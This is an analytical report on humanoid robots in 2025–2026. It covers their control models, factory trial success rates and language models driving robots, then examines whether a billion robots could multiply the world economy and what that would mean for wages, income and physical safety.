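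Many humanoids also have a smaller, faster controller that keeps them balanced. One is HOVER, from the chip company Nvidia and its research partners. According to *Simulation and Human Mocap*, HOVER can take instructions from a vision-language-action model, a joystick or a person in a headset, and converts them into motor signals at high frequency. Speed matters because a robot that trips has only a fraction of a second to move its foot. In Helix, the system that Figure introduced in 2025, one model interprets the scene seven to nine times a second while another adjusts the robot's upper body 200 times a second.

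Developers train the vision-language-action model mainly on examples. Many come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely by wearing a headset or moving the arms of a duplicate robot. Video of people doing the same work is cheaper to collect, but it doesn't record how hard they pressed or pulled. Simulated practice is cheaper still, but simulated objects never behave quite like real ones. Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* reports that Google DeepMind used all three for Gemini Robotics 2, and that AI models still can't do a wide range of complex tasks without specific training.

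Moving a trained model to a different robot takes much less work. Parada wrote that a compact version of Google DeepMind's model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

### Why walking came before handling objects

Humanoids could run and do backflips well before they could reliably tie a bin bag. Most people would find tying the bag easier, but the training methods work far better for walking.

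A simulator can represent a stiff foot on a hard floor quite accurately. The robot can measure most of what it needs for walking, mainly its joint angles and body tilt. Scoring an attempt is easy because the robot either stays up or falls over. Nvidia's researchers gave HOVER a year of simulated practice in about 50 minutes on one graphics chip, and it then worked on a real robot with no further training. Dancing is even more predictable because the robot has the whole routine in advance.

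Handling objects is harder than walking in every respect. A shirt can crumple in countless ways, the hand blocks the view of whatever it is holding, and a slight difference in friction can make a plate slip. Handling also requires more precision, since a robot can usually place a foot a centimetre off without harm but can't unlock a door if the key misses the lock by a centimetre.

In Google DeepMind's results for its July model, success varied widely with the details of the task. Apptronik's Apollo robot, fitted with five-fingered hands, unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed in a bulb in only 36%, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Unscrewing takes little more than gripping and turning, while screwing a bulb in also requires lining up the thread. The robot tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts, closed a ziplock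 bag in 40% and completed a dustpan task in 32%. With a different pair of hands, it picked objects up from a shelf in 76% of attempts and from a table in 68%, but from the floor in only 46%, presumably because it had to bend or crouch as well as grasp.

### Packing car parts at Mercedes-Benz

Parada introduced the next version of the model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) on 10 November. Google DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz tried it on car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. In the strongest factory result of late 2026, an Apollo 2 humanoid sorted loose metal brackets into containers with a 96% success rate (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026).

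Manufacturers call this job kitting. The robot took the brackets from bins of jumbled parts in the order the line would need them and put each one in the right place. It worked autonomously, with the planning model tracking the sequence and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moving the arms and hands. The trial is more informative than a staged demonstration because the job is dull and people really do it.

The demonstration was still a proof of concept. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line was running. The number of attempts matters because a small sample leaves the success rate uncertain. If the robot succeeded 48 times out of 50, its true success rate could plausibly be from 86% to 99%. With the same observed rate over 10,000 attempts, the uncertainty would be less than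 half a percentage point either way.

Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. If those are relative gains over the July model, a robot that used to succeed at a task 40% of the time would now succeed 52% to 80% of the time. That is fast progress for four months, but a household would still find such frequent failures very frustrating.

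### What 96% means over a shift

A robot that performs 1,000 actions in an eight-hour shift and succeeds at 96% of them will fail about 40 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. The table compares this with other success rates, assuming that each action succeeds or fails independently.

| Success rate per action | Failures in 1,000 actions | Average time between failures | Chance of completing ten actions in a row |
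|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 5 minutes | 35% |
| 96% | 40 | 12 minutes | 66% |
| 99% | 10 | 48 minutes | 90% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 8 hours | 99% |

The cost of the failures depends on how much of a person's time they take. If a person needs two minutes to sort out each one, 40 failures take 80 minutes, or a sixth of a shift. For a worker who costs $50,000 a year, that comes to about $8,300 a year per robot. The earlier payback calculation allowed 15% of the purchase price for repairs, electricity and supervision together, which is $3,000 a year for a $20,000 robot. At a 96% success rate, supervision alone would cost almost three times that.

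A robot that noticed its failed actions and retried them would need much less help. If each second attempt also had a 96% chance of success, only 1.6 actions in 1,000 would fail twice. In practice, second attempts tend to succeed less often, because the cause of the first failure, such as a bracket wedged in the corner of a bin, is often still there. Google DeepMind's planning model detects failed steps and retries them, so the 96% may already include second attempts.

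Google DeepMind's definition of one success is also unclear. If a success meant placing a complete set of ten brackets, the robot would be placing about 99.6% of individual brackets correctly, which would be close to a rate a factory could accept.

### Robots that have worked for longer

A few companies have published data from longer deployments. Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at BMW's plant in South Carolina, over about 1,250 hours of running time. The robots placed three parts at a time on a fixture for welding. Figure aimed for a cycle of 84 seconds, more than 99% of parts placed correctly in each shift, and no human interventions.

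Those totals work out to 72 parts an hour, a little over half the target pace of three parts every 84 seconds, or about 129 an hour. The robots may have lost some of that time waiting for the line, since a robot can't load a welding fixture that is still full. The 1,250 hours equal only about seven months of full-time work for one person. Figure found that the forearm, where it had packed motors and cables into a small space, was one of the parts most likely to fail.

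Agility Robotics said in the same month that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. Digit had been working there commercially since mid-2024, so the robots averaged fewer than 300 crates per working day, which a person could probably move in a couple of hours.

Michael Tam, UBTECH's chief brand officer, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the company's Walker S2 humanoid was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. Where a worker costs $50,000 a year, a $53,000 robot would pay for itself in about three years at 50% productivity, but at 30% it would need seven and a half years and would probably wear out first.

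All these figures predate the rapid software improvements of autumn 2026, so newer robots should do better. But the companies chose which numbers to publish, and none released a full record of stoppages and human help.

### Language models at the controls

In 2026, general-purpose language models, built mainly for writing, coding and computer work, turned out to be surprisingly good at operating robots. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, one of its employees connected the model to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams reported in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) that the painting was remarkably good after five attempts.

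Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had to do ten household and light industrial tasks. It practised each task five times and could keep any notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting and a different layout.

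OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 managed 43 and another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, 41. The average hides very uneven results:

- Every model walked the robot to its goal every time without disturbing a package.
- GPT-6.2 Astra never failed to play a melody on a toy piano, add a number on an abacus or fit a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor.
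- No model put a single piece of laundry in the washing machine.
- All the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at four of the tasks but never at laundry. On the remaining five tasks, which included playing a chess move and pouring water through a coffee dripper, it succeeded in 21 of 50 attempts, and it still has trouble handling a plate.

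Figure released a video in January 2026 of one of its robots emptying and refilling a real dishwasher without help, so the simulation results don't show that humanoids can't do the task. Figure had trained its system on real robot movements, while the language models in the simulation had just five practice attempts. The video shows only one success, so we can't work out a failure rate from it.

Language models are also improving on real hardware. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, tests them on a two-armed robot with 16 tasks, run 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It was the first model to tie a knot in a rope and the first to spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts. XDOF expects models to reach the top of its scale soon.

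Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot benchmarks and finds the same acceleration. The company has followed five of them since January 2025. By August 2026, the best system for each task succeeded at least 80% of the time on 25% of the tasks in those five benchmarks. Three months later, that share had risen to 43%. The previous rise, from 17% to 25%, had taken a year. Precision tasks had shown no measurable progress during that year, but the leading system's odds of success on them then rose 21-fold in three months.

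Success rates from different tests are hard to compare, though, because they evidently depend as much on the tasks and the software around the model as on the model itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 19.6% in XDOF's test, while 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports 66.3% for the same model controlling a robot directly, and 74.8% when it could also use OpenAI's coding tool. According to the article, Jim Fan, who directs robotics research at Nvidia, said that switching his team's system to Astra raised its benchmark scores to about 99% overnight.

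Delay is the main weakness of language models as robot operators. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, blames slow reasoning and internet connections for long gaps between commands, though it predicts that developers will overcome this. The AI company Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints themselves but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. It concluded that today's leading models can't control a humanoid without such a controller. Language models will therefore probably replace a humanoid's planning software sooner than the software that keeps it upright.

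Cost is another obstacle. Playground projects that, if progress since September continues, the top system will be able to complete 90% of the hardest tasks in one of the main tests on real robots by late 2027. Each task would take minutes and cost about $12, enough to pay a worker on $25 an hour for almost half an hour. Robots would need to do such tasks for well under a dollar each before most employers preferred them to people.

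### What Tesla has not solved

In October 2026, Musk told investors that Optimus's AI, electromechanical design and reliability all needed more work before Tesla could deliver robots to outside customers, Lambert reported. One requirement was that a robot should not wear out after a month of use.

That is a very low standard for a machine meant to replace a worker. Where labour costs $50,000 a year, a robot that did one person's work would save its owner about $4,200 a month, or about a fifth of a $20,000 purchase price. Musk did not say how long the current robots last.

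A Tesla engineer on the same call said the hand was one of the hardest parts of the hardware, along with custom gears that the company does not yet trust. Musk agreed that the hand was the main problem. The fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate things but tough enough to survive constant rubbing, because a robot's skin does not grow back.

Tesla is also still working on the basic design of Optimus's AI model, and it lacks the data to train it. Its cars collect driving data from customers every day, but Optimus has no customers. Tesla therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy.

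Building 10,000 to 20,000 robots would take 10 to 20 weeks at 1,000 a week, the rate Tesla's managers wanted to be capable of by the end of 2026. At Morgan Stanley's estimate of $46,000 per robot, the parts would cost roughly $500 million to $900 million, which Tesla can afford. Keeping thousands of robots running while their hands and gears wear out may be harder, although engineers would at least learn from the breakages what to fix.

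Musk promised a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. He said it would come within a month or two, which gives Tesla until about 21 December. He has good reason to stress the lack of programming, because many humanoid demonstrations follow a script. At a Tesla event in October 2024, people remotely controlled much of what the Optimus robots did. A new video would be more convincing if Tesla also published how many attempts it took.

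### Do robots have enough data?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in the journal *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots have a "100,000-year data gap". A person would need about that long to read the text used to train a large language model, and nobody has nearly as much data from robots. He doubted that video or simulation would close the gap soon. He advised using conventional engineering to make robots useful at a few jobs, then letting them collect data while they work. Goldberg co-founded a company that sells parcel-sorting robots based on this principle.

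By that measure, 10,000 robots in the Optimus Academy would need ten years of continuous practice to close the gap, and 20,000 would need five. The comparison is loose because an hour of folding shirts is not equivalent to an hour of reading. Still, Tesla's plan would probably produce a meaningful amount of data, though not enough to match language models' data by the end of 2027.

The data shortage would end quickly if robots sold well. If the number of humanoids grew steadily to a billion in 2036, there would be 1.6 million at the end of 2029, and together they could record 100,000 years of activity in just over three weeks. But customers won't buy 1.6 million robots until the robots work, and if Goldberg is right, they won't work well until they have the data.

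Developers hope to escape this circle by using data from elsewhere. Figure plans to teach its robots from first-person videos, and argues that a human-shaped robot can copy human movements more directly than other machines can. Tesla has had workers do ordinary tasks while wearing helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras. Mercer reported in *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) that Google cites modelling and simulation as ways to reduce the need for physical data. Google uses its Gemini 4 Argon model to create simulated training scenes from real ones and to analyse why robots fail.

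The success of language models is a better answer to Goldberg than any of these plans. A model that has learned from text, images and code what a T-shirt is and how people usually spread one out doesn't have to learn all of that from robot data. Robots still need such data for precise and fast movement, but they may need far less of it than Goldberg's comparison implies.

### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

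Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks developers are collecting the wrong kind of data. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people and at lower cost within decades.

He argues that humanoids are meant to take over human jobs without anyone changing the workplace, so they need something close to human dexterity. People rely heavily on touch for this, with thousands of sensors in the skin of each hand. The usual training data contain almost no information about touch. Video doesn't record force, and a person teleoperating a robot feels little of what its fingers touch.

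Developers reply that neural networks learned speech, images and language once they had enough examples, and will learn dexterity the same way. Brooks thinks they have misread that history. In speech recognition, engineers first split the sound into short slices and frequency bands, using methods from decades of work on telephones. The network then learned from data that already preserved what mattered to a human listener. Nobody has a comparable tradition for recording touch, so Brooks expects that more video will not be enough to teach robots dexterity.

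To show the limits of current methods, he quoted a list by Benjie Holson, a colleague at his company Robust.AI. Holson wrote that robots trained by demonstration had no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and precision of about one to three centimetres. He had also proposed tasks for a humanoid "Olympics", such as hanging up a shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out.

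Holson has since changed his mind about part of this. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Then he visited Physical Intelligence, an AI company whose robots had done both using vision alone, after training on more demonstrations.

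This is strong evidence against the claim that robots need touch for such tasks. A camera can often see the effects of force, such as a key that stops moving or a knife that bends, and the model can learn to respond to them. It is weaker evidence about dexterity in general, because people had guided the robots through each task hundreds of times, and Brooks argued that skills learned this way don't carry over to new tasks. The latest language models have weakened that objection too, since they attempt new tasks with little or no practice, though they still fail at many.

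Some developers are adding touch anyway. Mercer also reported on LingBot-Touch, a model that gives robots a common way to use readings from several kinds of touch sensor. If many developers adopt it, it could become something like the standard format for touch data that Brooks said was missing.

Musk's prediction depends on how soon humanoids can do useful work. In a later essay, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimated that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. If useful humanoids need a breakthrough in touch that is only now beginning, that demonstration would come in 2036 at the earliest, with mass production still to follow. Humanoids would not have to wait for the breakthrough if cameras are enough for most jobs.

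Brooks's criticism of the hands themselves has held up better. He wrote that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work, and a year later Musk described much the same problem. Software can improve in a few months, as it did in autumn 2026, but engineers have to wear out a hand to find out how long it lasts.

### Wheels, grippers and specialised machines

A robot doesn't need a human shape to do most of the jobs that humanoids do today. Factory and warehouse floors are flat, so a robot can move around on a wheeled base, which is cheaper than legs and can stand still without using its motors. About 12 of the 28 body actuators in the 2022 Optimus prototype were in its legs, including those at the joints that carry the most weight. Replacing the legs with wheels would therefore reduce the demand for precision screws, and meeting that demand is one of the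 hardest parts of building a billion robots. It would also largely remove the danger of a heavy robot falling on someone.

Google makes software for both wheeled and humanoid robots. Its *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says that a wheeled robot "excels indoors" while a humanoid may do better on uneven ground.

Robots can also use simpler tools than hands. The standard robot gripper, with two flat fingers that close together, dates from the mid-1960s, and Brooks notes that the German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 versions of it. Suction cups have become common for handling packages. Shippers have adopted soft packaging that suction cups can grip more easily, so businesses sometimes find it cheaper to change the object than to build a better hand.

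The case for humanoids is that one general design could replace many special ones. Figure's chief executive has argued that the alternative is millions of different robots, each for its own task. A factory that makes ten million identical humanoids can spread its costs over far more machines than a maker of 5,000 bracket sorters can. The owner of a humanoid can also give it another job when the first one ends. Homes have stairs, narrow gaps and hundreds of small chores, and few families would buy a separate machine for each chore.

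But better AI helps specialised machines too. The models that now control humanoids also run two-armed robots on fixed stands, and a cheap arm with a good model could take over many jobs before a humanoid is reliable enough to do them. Brooks has a stake in this, since Robust.AI makes wheeled warehouse robots. He expects plenty of "humanoid robots" by about 2040, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's humanoids. Whether such machines would count towards Musk's billion depends on how broadly people define "humanoid" by then.

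## Would a billion robots produce more than all people?

About 3.6 billion people have jobs, so a billion humanoid robots would do more work than all of them only if each robot did the work of more than 3.6 people. Musk puts the figure at five, which would be enough. But economic output does not rise in proportion to labour. Even a billion robots as good as he describes would be more likely to double the world economy than to multiply it by ten.

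### Musk's two claims about growth

Musk told the G20 meeting that AI software could add 20% to 30% to the world economy, or $20 trillion to $30 trillion a year. 杨 reported that Musk called this a rough estimate. According to InternetUA, he expected humanoid robots to make the economy at least ten times larger.

The Standard reported instead that robots could make the growth from AI ten times larger. That would add $200 trillion to $300 trillion a year and make the economy about three or four times its present size. InternetUA's version is probably right, because Musk had said much the same before. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he spoke in Saudi Arabia in May 2025 of "an economy ten times the size of the current global economy".

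Musk's reasoning seems to be multiplication. Akram (2026), in *Elon Musk at Davos 2026*, reported that Musk suggested economic output would be the average productivity of a robot times the number of robots. A billion robots that each did five people's work would equal 5 billion full-time workers. Adding the 3.6 billion people who work now gives 8.6 billion, or 2.4 times today's workforce.

So even by Musk's method, the economy would be 2.4 times its present size, or about three times if software added another 30%. Each robot would have to do the work of 32 people to make the economy ten times its present size. The tenfold claim fits his forecast for 2041 better, since 10 billion robots each doing the work of five people would enlarge the workforce about fifteenfold.

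A tenfold increase in ten years would also require growth of 26% a year. The world economy normally grows by about 3%.

### Can one robot do the work of five people?

Most of the fivefold gain could come from longer hours. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so a robot that never stopped would work 4.2 times as long. To match five people, it would have to work only 1.2 times as fast as a person. Robots need time for charging and repairs, however, and one that worked 80% of the week would have to be about 1.5 times as fast.

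| Robot's speed compared with a person's | Work done in a 40-hour week | Working 80% of all hours | Working all 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 people's | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 1 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 150% | 1.5 | 5 | 6.3 |

Most reported speeds are in the top half of the table. UBTECH rated its Walker S2 at 30% to 50% of a person's productivity and hoped to reach 80% by 2027, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, said that 80% might be enough for factories because robots need no breaks or holidays, so he evidently took these as hourly figures. If they are hourly, a Walker S2 that worked 80% of the hours in a week would do the work of 1 to 1.7 people.

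Aitu, a Chinese maker of sewing equipment, said its prototype humanoid works at 20% to 30% of human efficiency, and only on simple jobs such as loading fabric. A reporter watched it take ten seconds to bring a piece of cloth to the table, according to 钱江晚报's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成，但老板们已经坐不住了* (2026). MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, found that humanoids in Chinese factories rarely exceed human performance.

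Figure's robots have come much closer to human speed at one simple job. They sorted more than 22,000 packages from a nonstop conveyor in a livestream of just over 17 hours, or about one every 2.8 seconds. A person might take around three seconds. But a later run of nearly 40 hours involved four robots, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. If the first run did too, each robot sorted about 320 packages an hour. At that rate, a robot would sort 54,000 packages in a 168-hour week, about 1.1 times the 48,000 that a person would sort in 40 hours at one every three seconds.

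The fivefold figure also holds only if there is work at all hours. A factory that runs day and night employs four or five people in shifts to fill each position, and one robot could replace most of them. But a humanoid in a school or a restaurant would have little to do overnight, and one in a family home would be idle for most of the day.

Five is therefore plausible for a fast, reliable robot in a warehouse that never closes. It looks much too high as an average for a billion robots, especially as Musk expects many of them to be in homes. Even an average between one and two would be impressive, given that half a dozen executives and researchers told Reuters that today's humanoids lack the intelligence for general-purpose work (*China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*, 2026).

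### How much would output rise?

Extra workers raise output by less if they have no extra machines to use, as in a robot factory short of grinding machines. Economists often represent this with the Cobb–Douglas production function:

output = *A* × capital^0.3 × labour^0.7

Capital here means machines, buildings, vehicles and the like, and *A* is the level of technology. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) used the same labour exponent, 0.7, in *Explosive growth from AI automation*.

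If a billion robots each did the work of five workers, labour would rise by 139%, to about 2.4 times today's level. With everything else unchanged, output would rise by only 84%, because 2.4^0.7 is about 1.84. If capital also grew to 2.4 times its present level, output would too.

| Work done by each robot | Robots' labour compared with today's workforce | Extra output if capital is fixed | Extra output if capital grows as much as labour |
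|---|---|---|---|
| Half a person's | 14% | 10% | 14% |
| One person's | 28% | 19% | 28% |
| Two people's | 56% | 36% | 56% |
| Five people's | 139% | 84% | 139% |

A billion robots that each matched one person would thus add about a fifth to a quarter to the world economy. That is about as much as Musk expects from AI software alone. The extra output would still be worth more than $20 trillion a year, roughly the price of a billion robots at $20,000 each.

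The last column would require a great deal of building. If the world has about $2.50 of capital for every dollar of yearly output, its capital is worth nearly $300 trillion. Raising that to 2.4 times its present level would cost about $400 trillion, or more than 13 years of total investment at today's rate, not counting replacements for anything that wore out. A richer world could invest more each year, and robots could do much of the construction. Even so, if most of the robots arrived in 2035 and 2036, most of the new capital would arrive after 2036, and the supply of land and ore deposits can't grow at all.

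Housework also complicates Musk's claim, because gross domestic product, the usual measure of the economy, leaves out unpaid work at home. When a robot does a family's laundry, GDP includes the price of the robot but not the value of the clean clothes. A few hundred million household robots could therefore save people a vast amount of time but add little to measured growth.

### The case for explosive growth

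The calculation above adds a fixed number of robots to the economy once. Economists who think growth could become explosive start from the fact that robots, unlike people, can be bought with the economy's output, which they then increase.

Erdil and Besiroglu, researchers at Epoch AI, define explosive growth as more than 30% a year. They considered artificial workers that can do any job and calculated how cheap these would have to be for growth to settle above that rate. If *s* is the share of output that the economy invests, an artificial worker equal to one person must cost less than

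$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

They had in mind software running on computer chips, but the same formula can be applied to humanoids. The table rearranges it to give the share of output that the economy would have to invest. The last column assumes that robots last four years and that other capital loses 5% of its value each year.

| Price of robot | Work done, compared with one person | Investment needed if nothing wears out | Investment needed with wear |
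|---|---|---|---|
| $53,000 | half | 78% of output | more than all output |
| $53,000 | the same | 48% | 77% |
| $20,000 | the same | 24% | 39% |
| $20,000 | five times | 8% | 13% |

The world invests about 26% of its output. At Musk's price, robots that each did the work of five people would therefore be easily cheap enough for explosive growth, and robots that each did the work of one person would be cheap enough in a country that saved as much as China does. At today's robot prices and performance, explosive growth is impossible.

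The formula is limited to American data and to the growth rate that the economy eventually reaches, once artificial workers do most of the work. It also assumes that these workers can do every job. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays in investment would slow growth only slightly.

They also argue that technology would improve faster, because a larger artificial workforce could do more research. New ideas get harder to find over time, but they calculate that growth would still accelerate under fairly cautious assumptions. After weighing nine objections, including regulation and shortages of land and energy, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. That forecast is bold for economics but far weaker than Musk's, which has a deadline of 2036.

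### The weakest link

Many economists doubt that growth would accelerate so much, because most products need many different tasks, and doing more of one rarely makes up for doing less of another. They often cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, even though almost everything else worked. The economist Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) adds that the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year over the same period.

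Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put this into numbers. They ask what would happen if machines did some share *s* of the economy's work, measured by cost, with unlimited productivity, while the rest stayed as it was. Output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can make up for another. At σ = 1, the value implied by a Cobb–Douglas function, the gain would be infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which implies that output would rise by less than 20% if AI took over all the work people do at computers, about a third of the economy by cost.

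Musk's estimate for AI software, 20% to 30%, is thus close to the upper limit that two leading sceptics of explosive growth would accept. Other economists expect much less. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade, or about 1% in total, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that put it at 0.7 points a year, or about 7%. Both estimates date from 2024, before AI agents could do a day's programming unaided, and now look low.

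The tenfold claim is much harder to reconcile with this approach. With σ at 0.3, machines would have to do 99.5% of all work with unlimited productivity to make the economy ten times larger. If they did 95%, the economy would be only 3.6 times larger. With σ at 0.5, however, 90% would be enough for a tenfold increase. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody can measure directly for an economy full of capable robots.

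Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time. If automation continues at the pace typical of American business, annual growth in income per person rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040. Simulated incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless people remain essential for some tasks. Even the faster path falls far short of the 26% annual growth needed for a tenfold increase by 2036.

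Their evidence is weaker than their precise results suggest. They asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over each year, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". They also rely on the history of machines that could each do only a few things, which may be a poor guide to the effects of a robot that could do almost any physical job.

Working humanoids would remove some of the obstacles that Jones and Tonetti describe. Their examples of tasks that people may have to do for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) similarly treats physical tasks as the lasting bottleneck once AI can do everything else. Musk's robots are supposed to do this kind of work, so the objection is strongest against software alone. It would hold for humanoids too only if they couldn't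 do enough different jobs.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that growth could accelerate, but only after machines take over the vast majority of these weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a review of the research, includes a recent model in which growth becomes explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

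Epoch AI built a model, *GATE* (2025), that allows for both views. Users can choose how well tasks substitute for one another, how costly it is to expand capital quickly, and whether something like land stays in fixed supply. The model doesn't separate manual tasks from mental ones, so it can't show how much lower growth would be if robots lagged years behind software, which is the most likely situation in the early 2030s.

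The bottleneck argument seems the better guide for the period up to 2036. Explosive growth needs robots that can do nearly every job and enough time for them to multiply. In Musk's forecast, most of the billion robots would be less than two years old at the deadline.

### What would happen to jobs and wages?

If a robot can do a job, its cost limits what an employer will pay a person to do it. A $20,000 humanoid costs about $8,000 a year to own and run, while an American warehouse worker costs about $50,000. If the robot does one person's work, a worker who competes with it can't earn much more than $8,000 a year, or $4 an hour. If it does five people's work, the limit falls to $1,600 a year, or 80 cents an hour.

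In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale University, reaches the same conclusion about AI that can do all valuable work. He finds that wages would approach the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker. Total output would keep growing as people built more computers, so the share paid to workers, now about two thirds in the United States, would fall towards zero.

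Low wages would not necessarily make workers poorer, since robots would also make many goods cheaper. A person on $8,000 a year could live well if food, furniture and care cost a tenth of what they do now. But robots can't make more land in city centres, so rents there might rise as the robots' owners grew richer.

People might also keep their jobs for longer than this suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo thinks much of today's work may never be automated, because it isn't important enough to be worth the computing power. The same could be true of robots while they are scarce. If makers can sell every humanoid they build to chip factories and mines, few will be used for jobs such as cutting hair.

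Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, gave a more hopeful example in a November 2025 conversation with Musk, which Shimabukuro (2025) transcribed. He said that hospitals were hiring more radiologists because AI helped them study scans faster. They could then accept more patients, who still needed a doctor to diagnose them. This can happen whenever a machine does part of a job and people want much more of the result. The example is less reassuring for a warehouse worker whose whole job a robot can do.

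The transition would be hardest if it were sudden. On the steady path to a billion robots, about 840 million arrive in the last two years. If each did one person's paid job, together they would do the work of almost a quarter of the world's workers, and those workers would have very little time to find other work.

### Universal high income

Musk expects people not to need wages. The Washington Times quoted him predicting a "universal high income" with which "anyone can have any goods or services that they want", instead of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that covers the essentials. Work would become optional, something people did for pleasure like sport or a video game, according to money.ro's *Musk*. Gulf News' *Elon Musk asks US to ‘delete all agencies, mind its own business’* (2025) reported that he is also not sure money would still mean anything.

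A universal high income would first require enough output to fund it. The world now produces about $14,000 per person per year. Paying everyone $25,000 a year, which is not a high income in a rich country, would cost about $205 trillion annually, far more than the world produces. The payments would take 97% of output if a billion robots enlarged the economy by 84%, and 75% if the economy grew 2.4-fold. They would become affordable only in an economy ten times today's size, where they would take 18% of output. Musk's promise therefore depends on the tenfold claim, the weakest part of his forecast.

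Even if robots produced enough for everyone, people without robots might not receive any of it. Workers now get most of the economy's income because employers need them. If employers stopped needing them, the income would go to the owners of robots, factories, land and AI models, and everyone else would depend on governments to tax those owners. Governments raise much of their revenue from wages, so they would need new taxes to replace that revenue. Countries with few robot companies would have even less to tax, and would need help from the United States or China.

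Giving every family a robot to rent out would not solve this. With a billion robots competing for the same jobs, the rent for each would fall towards the $8,000 a year it cost to run and replace, leaving its owner almost no profit. The large profits would go to the owners of whatever remained scarce, perhaps electricity, chips or the best AI models. Everyone would need a share in those to have a high income.

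## What safety problems and rules would a billion robots bring?

The emergency-stop button on an ordinary factory robot cuts the power, and brakes lock the arm in position on its bolted base. A two-legged humanoid needs its motors to keep its balance, so it falls if someone cuts the power.

If a 70-kilogram robot of adult height toppled like a stiff pole, its head would hit the floor a little over a second later, at about 25 kilometres an hour. An alert adult could probably step aside, but a toddler or someone kneeling beside the robot might not be able to. A small, 25-kilogram humanoid would land with roughly a quarter of the energy.

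Engineers can program the robot to crouch or kneel before it cuts power. Crouching or kneeling takes clear floor space and an extra second or two, and it relies on software and sensors that may have just failed. Engineers can also make the robot stand still with its motors running, but then a machine strong enough to hurt someone still has power.

The simplest precaution is to keep people away from the robots. Agility's Digit, for example, has mostly worked in areas that people don't enter while it is running. But a humanoid that needs its own fenced area loses much of its advantage over a machine on a heavy wheeled base, which is cheaper and stays upright without power.

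### Standards and accidents

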